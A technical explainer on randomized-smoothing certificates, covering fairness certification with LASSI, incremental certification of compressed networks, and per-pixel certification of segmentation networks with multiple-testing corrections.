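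*LipNeXt* argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high where security is critical, and that lowering it would take many more samples. But for the heron, cutting δ from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies only reduces the radius from 0.632 to 0.628. Keeping the old lower bound would take a little over twice as many copies. Anyone who can't accept any risk of a false certificate still needs a method without sampling.

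## Two certificates in a chain: individual fairness and modified models

CERTIFY establishes one fact about one classifier, but some conclusions depend on two sampled facts. If similar job applicants have almost identical inputs to a classifier, and small input differences don't change its output, it treats those applicants the same. If a compressed network nearly always agrees with the original, and the original gives a stable answer, the compressed network does too. Sampling can lead to a wrong conclusion about either fact.

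### Who counts as similar

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, certify *individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people get the same decision. A model M is individually fair at a person x if

M(x) = M(x′) for every x′ similar to x

(Fairness between groups is a different property, which compares rates of decisions.)

We first have to define "similar". For a loan, it might mean a similar income and repayment history. For a photograph of a face, comparing pixels doesn't help, because a change of skin tone alters thousands of them. Their method, LASSI, uses a generative model called Glow, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its *code*) and can turn the code back into exactly the same image. LASSI averages the codes of faces with pale skin, averages the codes of faces without it, and takes the difference a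 as the direction of "paler". If z is the code of a photograph, the similar people are all those with codes

z + t·a, where −1 ≤ t ≤ 1

This is a line segment, so it contains infinitely many people and nobody can test them one by one.

A second network turns each code into a *representation* of 512 numbers, which is the classifier's only input. LASSI trains this network to keep the representations of similar people close together. Training can't guarantee this, so LASSI then bounds the distance between them by sampling.

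### Center smoothing: how far apart can similar people lie?

The smoothed classifier takes a majority vote, which doesn't work for 512-number representations because they almost never coincide. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the vote with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. A few outliers can't move this centre far, as they could an average.

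In LASSI, the noise moves a person back and forth along the line, with standard deviation 0.65. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the representations of 10,000 noisy copies. Finding the smallest ball exactly is too slow, so take as centre the sampled point with the smallest median distance to the others. Its ball is at most twice as large as the best one.
2. Check with a fresh batch that this ball really holds about half of the outputs. If it falls short by more than a tolerance Δ, abstain.
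3. With another fresh batch, find a radius r around the centre that contains a large fraction of the outputs, and return the distance D = 3r.

The required fraction comes from the formula for the smoothed classifier. With Kumar and Goldstein's usual tolerance of Δ = 0.05, the ball must still hold more than 55% of the outputs when the noise is centred on the most distant similar person, 1/0.65 = 1.54 standard deviations away. It must therefore hold at least

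Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + 1.54) = 95.2%

of the outputs around the original person. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 copies raises this to 96.8%.

The other person's own ball holds at least 45% of the outputs around that person. The first ball holds more than 55% of the same outputs, and the two shares add up to more than 100%, so the balls must share a point. One ball has radius r and the other has radius at most 2r, so their centres are at most 3r apart.

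### The certificate and its proof

Next, LASSI runs CERTIFY on the classifier, with the original person's centre as the input, and obtains a radius R. LASSI issues the fairness certificate if neither step abstains and D < R.

Give the first step a share δ₁ and the second a share δ₂. There are only two ways to go wrong:

- D is too small, so a similar person lies further away than D. This has probability at most δ₁.
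- R is too large, so the classifier's answer changes within R. This has probability at most δ₂.

If neither error occurs and D < R, every similar person lies within D of the centre, and so within R, and gets the same class. A false certificate therefore requires at least one of the two errors, and by the union bound its probability is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The point tested in the second step depends on the first step's samples, but the bound still holds because CERTIFY draws fresh noise and its guarantee applies to any input.

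Peychev and colleagues use the earlier papers' settings, δ₁ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.001, so the confidence is 98.9%. δ₁ consists of 0.005 for finding a good centre and 0.005 for measuring the distance.

LASSI has to divide the failure probability between its two tests because it doesn't fix its claims before sampling. If an operator chose a distance of 5 in advance and tested "similar people lie within 5" and "the answer is constant within 5", each test could use the full 0.011. In LASSI, the samples determine where the two bounds meet, so an error in either bound can produce a false certificate, but the operator doesn't have to guess the right distance.

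The phrase "every similar person" is also slightly stronger than what the proof establishes. In Kumar and Goldstein's argument, the other person's centre comes from sampling too, and it can be bad with probability up to 0.005. The proof covers any one similar person chosen before that person's noise is drawn. It can't cover infinitely many sampled centres at once, because adding up infinitely many small failure probabilities gives no useful bound. It would cover every similar person if we could compute the other people's centres exactly.

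### What LASSI certified

Peychev and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and FairFace, which has about 98,000 photographs of faces balanced by race. Each certificate took up to six seconds, so they certified only 312 test images from CelebA and 343 from FairFace. The table compares LASSI with the same networks trained without regard to fairness.

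| Task | Sensitive attribute | Standard: accuracy | Standard: certified fair | LASSI: accuracy | LASSI: certified fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Pale skin | 86.3% | 0.6% | 85.9% | 98.0% |
| Smiling | Young | 86.3% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 98.8% |
| Smiling | Pale skin, young and blond | 86.2% | 0.0% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Earrings | Heavy makeup | 81.6% | 20.5% | 82.3% | 98.7% |
| Over or under 30 | Race (Black) | 69.0% | 5.7% | 72.0% | 95.0% |
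| Nine age groups | Race (Black) | 42.2% | 0.0% | 41.5% | 65.9% |

The gain in certified fairness came with almost no loss of accuracy. Simply adding artificial images of similar people to the training data raised the certified share much less, to 12.2% for smiling and pale skin.

The 0.6% in the first row is the share of people for whom the procedure could establish that the standard network is fair. The other 99.4% are not necessarily treated unfairly. When Peychev and colleagues compared each photograph with the two ends of its line, the standard network gave all three the same answer for 78.4% of people, but the procedure couldn't establish fairness for most of them. With LASSI, the answers matched for 99.6% of people and the procedure established fairness for 98.0%, so few cases are left undecided.

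A low issue rate also makes the certificates less trustworthy. The budget allows false certificates for 1.1% of images on average, but only 0.6% of images received a certificate, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that all of them are false. At an issue rate of 98%, the same budget allows only about one certificate in 90 to be false.

Far fewer certificates turned out to be false in practice. Across 150 runs with different networks and attributes, Peychev and colleagues found eight certified images with a different answer at an end of their line. The reported rates imply about 21,800 certificates, so about one in 2,700 failed this check. But the check covers only the ends of each line, so it can miss a change of answer in between.

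The certified share also depends heavily on the choice of line. With two other published ways of computing the pale-skin direction, the standard network's certified share was 34.0% and 89.0% instead of 0.6%, though the lines also differed in length. A regulator who chooses the direction and length therefore determines much of the result before any sampling.

The line also does not necessarily contain everyone whom a human would call similar. To check this, Peychev and colleagues used computer-drawn shapes, for which they had true images of each object from 15 angles. LASSI certified 81.3% of 300 test images. For one image (0.3%), the true views received different answers, and LASSI had not certified any of those views. This is encouraging, but a single failure is weak evidence.

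Others have since extended both halves of the method. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness*, apply the same comparison of D with R to people in a social network and certify about 90% of them. For outputs that aren't classes, *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the possible outputs into regions, discards outliers before averaging, and bounds the probability that the result stays in a chosen region.

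### Reusing a certificate for a compressed network

Companies often compress a network for phones and other small devices by storing its weights with fewer digits (*quantization*) or deleting the smallest ones (*pruning*). The original network's certificates don't apply to the compressed one, and certifying it from scratch can take hours. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) instead reuse the samples from the original certification.

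Let p be the probability that the original network labels a noisy copy "heron", and let w be the probability that the two networks give a noisy copy different labels. If the compressed network does not label a copy "heron", then either the original doesn't either, or the two labels differ. The compressed network therefore labels a noisy copy "heron" with probability at least p − w.

Neither p nor w is known. The old certificate supplies a lower bound L on p, with share δ₁. To bound w, the method runs the compressed network on some of the *same* noisy copies, counts the disagreements with the original's stored answers, and computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound U with share δ₂. With confidence 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, the compressed network's probability of "heron" is at least L − U. If L − U exceeds 1/2, its smoothed version has the radius

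σΦ⁻¹(L − U)

We use the union bound twice here, first to add probabilities over the noise, which gets us from p and w to p − w, and then to add failure probabilities over the samples. The second use doesn't need independence, so L and U can come from the same noisy copies, without running the original network again.

In the earlier heron example, σ = 0.5 and L = 0.897. Suppose we run the compressed network on 5,000 of the original 100,000 copies and it disagrees with the original network on 10. With δ₂ = 0.001, U is 0.0048, so L − U = 0.892 and the radius is 0.619, compared with 0.632 for the original. If we ignored the old samples and ran CERTIFY on the compressed network with 5,000 copies and the whole budget of 0.002, the radius would be only 0.606 if 90% of the copies were classified as herons. Matching 0.619 would take about 13,000 copies.

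The method saves samples because it takes fewer to estimate the probability of a rare event. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability near 0.05 takes about a fifth of the samples needed for the same accuracy near 0.5. Quantization and light pruning cause very few disagreements. With 1,000 copies per image, the average U was between 0.006 and 0.010 on their main networks. If L is already above about 0.99, the original probability also takes few samples to estimate, so the method runs CERTIFY on the compressed network instead.

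They measured the speed-up by comparing the times needed to reach the same average radius, counting an abstention as a radius of zero. For a quantized network on CIFAR-10, the time fell from 2.91 hours to 0.71, a factor of 4.1. On ImageNet, the factor was only 1.24 to 1.33. After pruning 20% of the weights of the ImageNet network, U rose to between 0.07 and 0.09, and reusing the samples was sometimes slower than starting again (a factor of 0.87). These times exclude certifying the original network, so the method saves time overall only when that certificate already exists or many variants share it.

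Sharing also saves some of the budget. Suppose a company certifies ten compressed versions of a network for the same photograph, each with a budget of 0.002. The union bound over all ten certificates counts the original network's share of 0.001 only once, so the probability that any of them fails is at most 0.001 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.011 instead of 0.020. But one bad L can make all ten certificates false together.

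### Equal and unequal shares

Ugare and colleagues split the budget equally, while LASSI gives one step ten times as much as the other. To see how much this matters, suppose the heron's total budget is 0.05 and we want to show that the compressed network answers "heron" at least 88.7% of the time. Bounding p is the easy test, because it has 100,000 samples. Bounding w is the hard one, because every sample requires a new run. If the networks never disagree, we need this many new runs:

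| Share for p (easy) | Share for w (hard) | New runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | about 330 |
| 0.001 | 0.049 | about 300 |
| 0.049 | 0.001 | about 600 |

Giving nearly all of the failure budget to the hard test saves about 9% of the runs, but giving nearly all of it to the easy test almost doubles their number. An equal split is therefore a safe choice when we don't know which test will be harder, and it is the best choice if the two are equally hard. It also can't waste many runs. With no disagreements and a fixed limit on U, the number of runs is proportional to ln(1/δ₂), so raising δ₂ from half of the budget to all of it saves at most 19% when δ = 0.05 and 9% when δ = 0.001.

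For the same reason, LASSI's uneven split of the failure probability hardly matters. Swapping the shares, so that the classifier gets 0.01 and center smoothing gets 0.001, would raise the largest possible R from 3.81σ to 3.91σ. The fraction of outputs that the ball must contain would increase only from 96.8% to about 97.1%.

The operator must choose the shares before seeing the samples. If someone tries both of the unequal splits in the table and keeps whichever one yields a certificate, each bound can fail with probability up to its larger share. The union bound then limits the total failure probability only to 0.049 + 0.049 = 0.098, almost twice the stated budget. This mistake is easy to make with stored samples, because the original model's count is already known when the second test begins.

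### When one step abstains

If center smoothing abstains, LASSI has no D. The classifier's radius R may still be large, but we don't know whether similar people fall inside it. If CERTIFY abstains, we know that similar people lie close together but not whether a class boundary runs between them. Either way, the proof lacks one of the two facts it needs, so LASSI cannot issue a certificate.

Abstentions therefore add up along a chain. If each of the two steps abstains 5% of the time, the chain can abstain up to 10% of the time, even before we compare D with R. We can rerun a step that abstained only if the total failure probability includes a share for every attempt.

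It is also an error to drop the samples on which a classifier abstained. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) found this error in the published code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method whose classifier can reject noisy copies. The code divided by the number of copies that remained, then put the result into the usual radius formula.

Suppose the classifier labels 54% of noisy copies "heron", labels 6% "stork" and rejects 40%. Herons make up 90% of the labelled copies, which would give a radius of 1.28σ. That radius is invalid because the theorem concerns the probability over all noisy copies, and an attacker's change can alter which copies get rejected. In the worst case, moving the image by 1σ reduces herons to 18% and raises storks to 29%, so the answer changes to "stork" inside the claimed radius.

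A valid calculation bounds two probabilities and gives each half of the budget. One is the probability of "heron", here 54%. The other is the probability of "heron or rejected", here 94%, which leaves at most 6% for all rivals together. Ignoring sampling error, the general formula then gives

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.54) − Φ⁻¹(0.06)) = 0.83σ

A true fairness certificate doesn't rule out abstention. LASSI's certificate compares the smoothed classifier's answers, which a deployed system has to estimate with a procedure such as PREDICT. If D is only just below R, PREDICT may abstain on a similar person near the edge, as it does on an attacked image, so that one person receives a decision while another who differs only in skin tone does not.

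## Two million pixels: certifying every part of a segmented image

LASSI's certificate uses two tests. Certifying a *segmentation network* takes far more, because the network gives every pixel of an image its own label, such as "road", "car" or "person". Developers use these networks in self-driving cars and medical imaging, where one wrong patch of labels can matter a lot.

Small changes to the input fool segmentation networks too. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) added a change of length at most 0.16 to a street photograph, enough to shift one colour value by 41 brightness levels or a hundred values by 4 each. An ordinary network then produced a very different segmentation. Their algorithm, SegCertify, certifies a label for each pixel and was the first to do so for large networks and realistic photographs.

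Many of the photographs come from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, each 1024 pixels high and 2048 wide. Each image has 2,097,152 pixels, so a full certificate contains that many simultaneous claims.

### Two direct methods that fail

One could treat the whole segmentation as a single class and run CERTIFY on it, so that two segmentations count as the same class only if they agree on every pixel. This single test gets the whole failure budget, but one unstable pixel can make CERTIFY abstain on the entire image. Suppose a pixel on the edge of a car gets its most common label on only 45% of the noisy copies. No complete segmentation can then appear on more than 45% of them, so CERTIFY abstains. Even if every pixel kept its label on all but one in a million copies, independently of the others, the whole segmentation would stay the same on only 12% of them.

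The other direct method runs CERTIFY separately for each pixel, using the same noisy copies for all of them. The radius for the image is then the smallest radius of any pixel, and if CERTIFY abstains on even one pixel, the image again gets no certificate. The confidence also no longer holds for all pixels jointly, because a failure probability of 0.001 per pixel allows up to 2,097 false claims per image on average.

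Dividing the 0.001 failure probability equally among the 2,097,152 pixels restores the overall confidence and leaves each pixel about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Fischer and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive, which is too strong, because the number of noisy copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Showing that a perfectly stable pixel has a majority label takes 31 copies instead of 10. A pixel that keeps its label on 55% of copies needs about 3,700 copies instead of 950 for an even chance of passing. The unstable pixel is the more serious problem, because it has no majority label, however many copies are tested.

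### How SegCertify works

SegCertify lets the procedure abstain on single pixels. The user first fixes a threshold probability τ of at least 1/2. This defines a *thresholded model*, which gives a pixel its most common label under noise if that label's probability exceeds τ, and otherwise abstains on the pixel. SegCertify tests these probabilities with samples:

1. Run the network on n₀ noisy copies of the image, and take each pixel's most frequent label as a guess.
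2. Run the network on n fresh noisy copies, and count the number k of copies on which each pixel gets its guessed label.
3. For each pixel, compute the p-value P(Bin(n, τ) ≥ k).
4. Apply a correction for multiple tests, so that the probability of even one false pass is at most δ.
5. Keep the guessed label where the test passes, and abstain elsewhere. Return the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ) for the whole image.

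CERTIFY finds the largest radius that the votes support, whereas SegCertify fixes the radius in advance, at 0.169 when σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. Because the radius is fixed, an unstable pixel can't reduce it for the other pixels, though a very stable pixel doesn't get a larger one either.

The tests for all the pixels use the same noisy copies of the image, which is valid because the union bound does not require the tests to be independent. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the thresholded model beyond segmentation, to explanations of what a network responds to.

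The following table shows what two million tests cost under the Bonferroni correction with δ = 0.001.

| | One test | 2,097,152 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per test | 0.001 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Agreeing votes needed out of 100, τ = 0.75 | 89 | 98 |
| Fewest copies with which any pixel can pass, τ = 0.95 | 135 | 419 |

The last row assumes that all n copies agree. The p-value is then τⁿ, which for τ = 0.95 first falls below 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ at n = 419. With fewer copies, SegCertify must abstain on every pixel of the image, however stable the network is.

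The same formula gives the highest usable threshold τ for a given number of copies. With 300 copies, it is about 0.931. When Fischer and colleagues raised τ on Cityscapes with 300 copies, accuracy fell gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed.

### Holm's procedure

The Bonferroni correction tests every pixel at the same strict level, δ/N, where N is the number of pixels. Sture Holm published a better procedure in 1979. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with δ/N, the second with δ/(N − 1), the third with δ/(N − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its level and certifies only the pixels before that point.

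Suppose an image has five pixels, τ is 0.75, δ is 0.05 and we have 30 noisy copies:

| Agreeing votes | p-value | Bonferroni level | Holm level | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | certifies | certifies |
| 29 | 0.0020 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | certifies | certifies |
| 28 | 0.0106 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | abstains | certifies |
| 27 | 0.0374 | 0.01 | 0.025 | abstains | abstains and stops |
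| 20 | 0.89 | 0.01 | not reached | abstains | abstains |

The pixel with 28 votes benefits from Holm's procedure. The pixel with 27 votes would pass a test at 0.05, but the procedure tests it at 0.025, where it fails.

Even though the levels relax along the way, the probability of wrongly certifying any pixel stays at most δ. To prove this, call a pixel bad if the probability of its guessed label is at most τ, and let b be the number of bad pixels. By the union bound, the chance that any bad pixel has a p-value of δ/b or less is at most δ. Suppose the procedure certifies some bad pixels, and consider the first of them. Only good pixels came before it, so at least b pixels remained and its level was at most δ/b. Its p-value was therefore δ/b or less, which happens with probability at most δ.

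Holm's levels are never below δ/N, so his procedure certifies everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. The proof uses only the union bound, so it holds under any dependence between pixels.

Holm's procedure helps only a little on a Cityscapes image. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, the first pixels still need 98 votes. A pixel with 97 votes passes only after about 77% of the image has passed, and one with 96 votes only after about 97%. It also cannot reduce the minimum of 419 copies at τ = 0.95, because the smallest p-value must still be at most δ/N.

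Fischer and colleagues' measurements agree with this. Replacing Holm's procedure with Bonferroni raised the share of abstentions on Cityscapes by at most about 0.3 percentage points when they ran the network at a single image size, and by 1.7 points when they averaged its output over several sizes. They suggest that most pixels' probabilities lie far from τ, so a slightly different level rarely matters. Still, Holm's procedure takes only 0.1 seconds per image, so there is little reason not to use it.

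#### Tolerating a few errors

One false label among two million is often harmless. Fischer and colleagues therefore also consider the *k-FWER*, the probability of making k or more false claims. If it is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the image has fewer than k false labels. The ordinary family-wise error rate is the case k = 1.

The simplest way to keep the probability of k or more false claims at or below δ is to test each pixel at level kδ/N. The expected number of false claims is then at most kδ, and it would exceed kδ if k or more occurred with probability above δ. Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano developed a stepwise version that resembles Holm's procedure, and SegCertify can use it without any other change.

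Suppose we tolerate false labels on 0.1% of a Cityscapes image, or 2,097 pixels. With the simple version, each pixel's level rises to about one in a million. A pixel then needs 94 votes out of 100 at τ = 0.75 instead of 98, and 270 copies suffice at τ = 0.95 instead of 419. Tolerating a single error lowers the number of copies only from 419 to 405. But Fischer and colleagues found a large gain from one tolerated error in simulations with a million parts. Because votes come in whole numbers, a small change of level can lower the requirement by one vote, and many pixels may have exactly the new minimum.

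The drawback is that we don't know where the false labels are. If 2,097 of them formed a square, it would be about 46 pixels on each side and could cover a distant pedestrian.

### What SegCertify achieved

Fischer and colleagues first compared the methods on simulated data with 100 parts and two classes. The classifier erred on 99 of the parts with probability γ and on the remaining one with probability 5γ. They set τ = 0.75 and δ = 0.001, and used 100 samples for the guesses and 100 for the tests. The joint test failed almost as soon as γ rose above zero. Separate CERTIFY runs worked until they could no longer prove a majority class for the error-prone part, and then certified nothing. SegCertify still certified the other parts.

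It did certify fewer of them as γ grew, mainly because the second batch was too small. A part that is correct 90% of the time needs 93 correct votes out of 100 to pass the test under Bonferroni, and it has only a 21% chance of getting them. Fischer and colleagues blame wrong guesses from the first batch, but such a part has practically no chance of losing a majority vote among 100 copies. When Fischer and colleagues used 1,000 samples in each batch, SegCertify certified nearly every part that it should have.

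They then tested 100 images from Cityscapes and 100 from Pascal Context, a more varied dataset with 59 classes and images of 480 by 480 pixels. The table gives results with n₀ = 10 and δ = 0.001, for a network they ran on images shrunk to half their width and height. "Correct" means that SegCertify certified the right label, so abstentions lower this figure.

| Collection | σ | τ | n | Radius | Correct | Abstained | Seconds per image |
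|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 76 |
| Cityscapes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% | 76 |
| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.41 | 86% | 9% | 229 |
| Cityscapes | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 82% | 16% | 229 |
| Pascal Context | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 48% | 9% | 16 |
| Pascal Context | 0.50 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.34 | 36% | 21% | 16 |
| Pascal Context | 0.25 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.41 | 45% | 21% | 38 |
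| Pascal Context | 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 30% | 44% | 38 |

Without certification, the same noise-trained network labels 89% of Cityscapes pixels and 47% of Pascal Context pixels correctly. SegCertify therefore loses almost no accuracy at the smallest radius, even though it abstains on 6% to 9% of pixels. Fischer and colleagues conclude that most abstentions fall on pixels that the network would have mislabelled, or on parts of the image that the benchmark ignores, such as the hood of the camera car. Training with noise causes a larger loss than certification does. A network trained without noise reaches 96% on Cityscapes and 74% on Pascal Context, so noise training lowers accuracy on Pascal Context by 27 points.

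Shrinking the images also helps, because it averages out some of the noise. With σ = 0.50 on full-size Cityscapes images, the share of correct certified labels is only 34%, compared with 86% at half size.

#### Where the time goes

Certifying an image at n = 100 takes 76 seconds, almost 200 times as long as the 0.4 seconds for a single run of the network. About 30 of the 76 seconds are spent computing two million p-values, one for each pixel. A program could avoid this by computing 101 p-values once and looking up the right one for each pixel, since 100 copies allow only 101 possible vote counts.

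Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid sampling altogether. Their segmentation network, like *LipNeXt*, has a limited rate of change, so one run per image is enough. They compare it with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, counting abstentions as errors:

| Length of the change | Method | Runs per image | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
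|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Network with limited rate | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 60 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62 |
| 0.17 | Network with limited rate | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63 |

SegCertify does poorly with 60 runs because so many tests (one million here) share the failure probability. Even 60 unanimous votes can only show that a probability exceeds about 0.71. To reach a radius of 0.17 with that threshold, the noise must have σ of at least 0.31, and Massena and colleagues used 0.4. With 120 runs they could use 0.2, and accuracy more than doubled.

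Massena and colleagues say their network is about 600 times faster than SegCertify. But SegCertify takes only 3.5 seconds longer when the number of runs doubles from 60 to 120, so running the network must account for only about 7 of its 63 seconds. If it spends most of the rest computing p-values, as seems likely, a lookup table would reduce the advantage to perhaps 70 times, which would still be a large gap for a moving car. The researchers acknowledge that smoothing with many samples gives the stronger certificates.

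### Two reasons for an abstention

SegCertify may abstain on a pixel for two reasons. The probability of the pixel's top label may be at or below τ, in which case the thresholded model abstains by definition and more sampling won't help. Or the probability may be above τ, but the votes are too weak to establish it or the first batch produced a wrong guess at the top label. More copies solve this second problem. You can't tell from a blank pixel which reason applies.

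On a Cityscapes image with τ = 0.75, SegCertify will almost certainly abstain on a pixel that gets its top label on 70% of noisy copies, whether it uses 100 copies or a million. A pixel that gets its top label on 95% of copies is well above the threshold, but with 100 copies it reaches the required 98 votes only 12% of the time, so SegCertify usually abstains on it too. With 500 copies, the same pixel needs 432 votes and passes practically every time.

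With 100 copies, a pixel needs about 98% agreement to pass a nominal threshold of 75%, though the certified radius still corresponds to 75%. Since the less stable pixels are already lost, one might as well use more copies and claim a larger radius. On Cityscapes, going from τ = 0.75 with 100 copies to τ = 0.95 with 500 copies multiplied the radius by 2.4 and tripled the time, while abstentions rose only from 6% to 9%.

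The opposite happens in Fischer and colleagues' experiments on three-dimensional objects, where the network assigns each of 2,048 points to a part of an object, such as the wing of an aircraft. With 1,000 copies and τ = 0.75, a point needs agreement on only about 82% of copies, so weak evidence explains few of the abstentions. Yet SegCertify abstained on 32% of points for one of their networks. Noise moves the points themselves, and a point that has moved from the wing to the body belongs to a different part.

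In photographs, the unstable pixels cluster where two objects meet. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, found that in Cityscapes images SegCertify abstained on 19% of the pixels near a boundary and 5% of the others.

An attacker may be unable to change some of the blank pixels, and is even less likely to be able to change them all together. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, point out that SegCertify certifies each pixel as though the attacker could choose a separate change for it, when the attacker must choose one change for the whole image. Changing the top left corner may have little effect on labels in the bottom right. They add less noise near the pixels whose labels are being certified and more noise far away,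 then calculate the maximum number of labels a single change can alter. This gives stronger guarantees, but Massena and colleagues cite a figure of 153,600 runs and about 20 minutes per image.

### Which output stays the same?

Fischer and colleagues state in their theorem that wherever the thresholded model gives a label on the original image, it gives the same label on every changed image within the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). Their proof applies the smoothing theorem to each pixel, with τ as the lower bound on the top label's probability. But the smoothing theorem only guarantees that this probability stays above 1/2, while the thresholded model keeps the label only if the probability stays above τ.

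Suppose τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, and a pixel gets the label "person" on 80% of noisy copies. A change of length 0.16 lies within the radius of 0.169. By the formula used for the heron, the share of "person" can fall to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) − 0.16/0.25) = Φ(0.84 − 0.64) = 58%

"Person" is still the majority label, but the thresholded model now abstains. The worst-case network from the proof of the smoothing theorem behaves this way, so Fischer and colleagues' theorem is false as worded.

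The correct guarantee is weaker but still useful. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified pixel keeps its majority label throughout the radius. No other label can then have probability above 1/2, let alone above τ, so the thresholded model either gives the same label or abstains. For example, an attacker limited to that radius may be able to make the model abstain on a pixel certified as person, but can't make it label the pixel as road.

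The difference matters in practice because Fischer and colleagues have no separate prediction procedure and also use SegCertify to predict. A pixel with 58% agreement has essentially no chance of getting 98 votes out of 100. The certified accuracies in the tables are therefore valid for a system that outputs each pixel's majority label, but not for one that leaves blank every pixel that fails the test.

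We can also preserve the thresholded decision by testing against a higher probability than the τ the model uses. The top label stays above τ throughout the same radius if its probability on the original image exceeds Φ(2Φ⁻¹(τ)). For τ = 0.75, this is 0.911, and the test needs at least 232 copies of a Cityscapes image. For τ = 0.95, it is 0.9995, and the minimum rises to almost 43,000 copies.

Later papers repeat the stronger wording. Anani and colleagues restate the theorem for the thresholded model. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, explicitly describe SegCertify as guaranteeing that the top label's probability is at least τ at every image within the radius. The example above contradicts that guarantee.

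Hashemi and colleagues also propose a competing method, and report that it leaves less than 0.1% of Cityscapes pixels uncertified, where SegCertify leaves between 7% and 39%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the new method samples random changes within the radius and guarantees only that the certified labels survive at least 99% of such changes. An attacker doesn't choose changes at random. In an image with six million colour values, the few directions that fool the network make up a negligible share of the possibilities, so almost every random change is harmless. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a distribution of changes, and leave the worst case to later work.

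### Coarser labels instead of abstentions

The model often gives a pixel different labels in different noisy copies of the image, even when those labels mean nearly the same thing. If it labels the pixel a car in half the copies and a truck in the other half, SegCertify abstains, although "vehicle" would be correct for both labels and enough for a driver deciding whether to brake.

Anani and colleagues' algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, arranges the labels in a tree. For Cityscapes, "bus" belongs to "vehicle", which belongs to "dynamic obstacle". The algorithm first runs the network on a small batch of noisy copies and averages the probabilities it assigns to each label. The smaller the gap between a pixel's two most probable labels, the coarser the level the algorithm chooses for it. It then draws fresh copies, replaces each label with its ancestor at the chosen level, and tests the resulting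 votes against τ as before.

Like CERTIFY's guess, the choice of level comes from a separate batch and uses none of the allowed failure probability. Each pixel still has only one test. Anani and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction.

A coarse label is easier to certify but gives the user less information, and an algorithm could avoid abstaining altogether by labelling every pixel "thing". Anani and colleagues therefore score each pixel by *certified information gain*. A correct certified label that covers G of the C original classes scores 1 − ln G/ln C. A label for a single original class therefore scores 1, one that covers four of the 19 Cityscapes classes scores 0.53, and one that covers all 19 scores 0. Wrong labels and abstentions also score 0.

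They compared the two algorithms on 200 full-size images from each of four collections. ACDC contains street scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness, and COCO-Stuff contains everyday photographs with 171 classes. These results use 100 copies and τ = 0.75:

| Collection | σ | Abstained: SegCertify | Abstained: AdaptiveCertify | Information gain: SegCertify | Information gain: AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
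| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Cityscapes | 0.50 | 26% | 15% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| ACDC | 0.25 | 21% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Pascal Context | 0.25 | 20% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.25 | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.50 | 45% | 32% | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Abstentions fall by between a fifth and two-fifths, and they fall most when there is heavy noise or there are many classes. Near boundaries in Cityscapes images, the abstention rate drops from 19% to 14%. The information gain improves much less, because some of the new labels are wrong and the correct ones receive only partial credit.

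The size of the improvement in information gain is also a little uncertain, because Anani and colleagues chose the cut-offs for each level by maximising this score on the first 100 test images of each collection, and the comparison includes those images. The certificates are still valid, since they depend only on the fresh noise. The overlap doesn't account for the drop in abstentions either, because merging labels can only add votes for the guessed label.

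A simpler rule could do without the cut-offs. It would take the guessed label and its ancestors from the first batch, count the votes for each in the second, and report the most specific one that passes at level δ/N. A pixel would then never get a coarse label where the votes support a specific one. A single δ/N share of the failure probability covers all the levels because the claims are nested, so every vote for "bus" is also a vote for "vehicle". If any false claim passes, the least specific false claim must pass too, and that has probability at most δ/N.

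## Circuits and explanations: certifying which parts of a network matter

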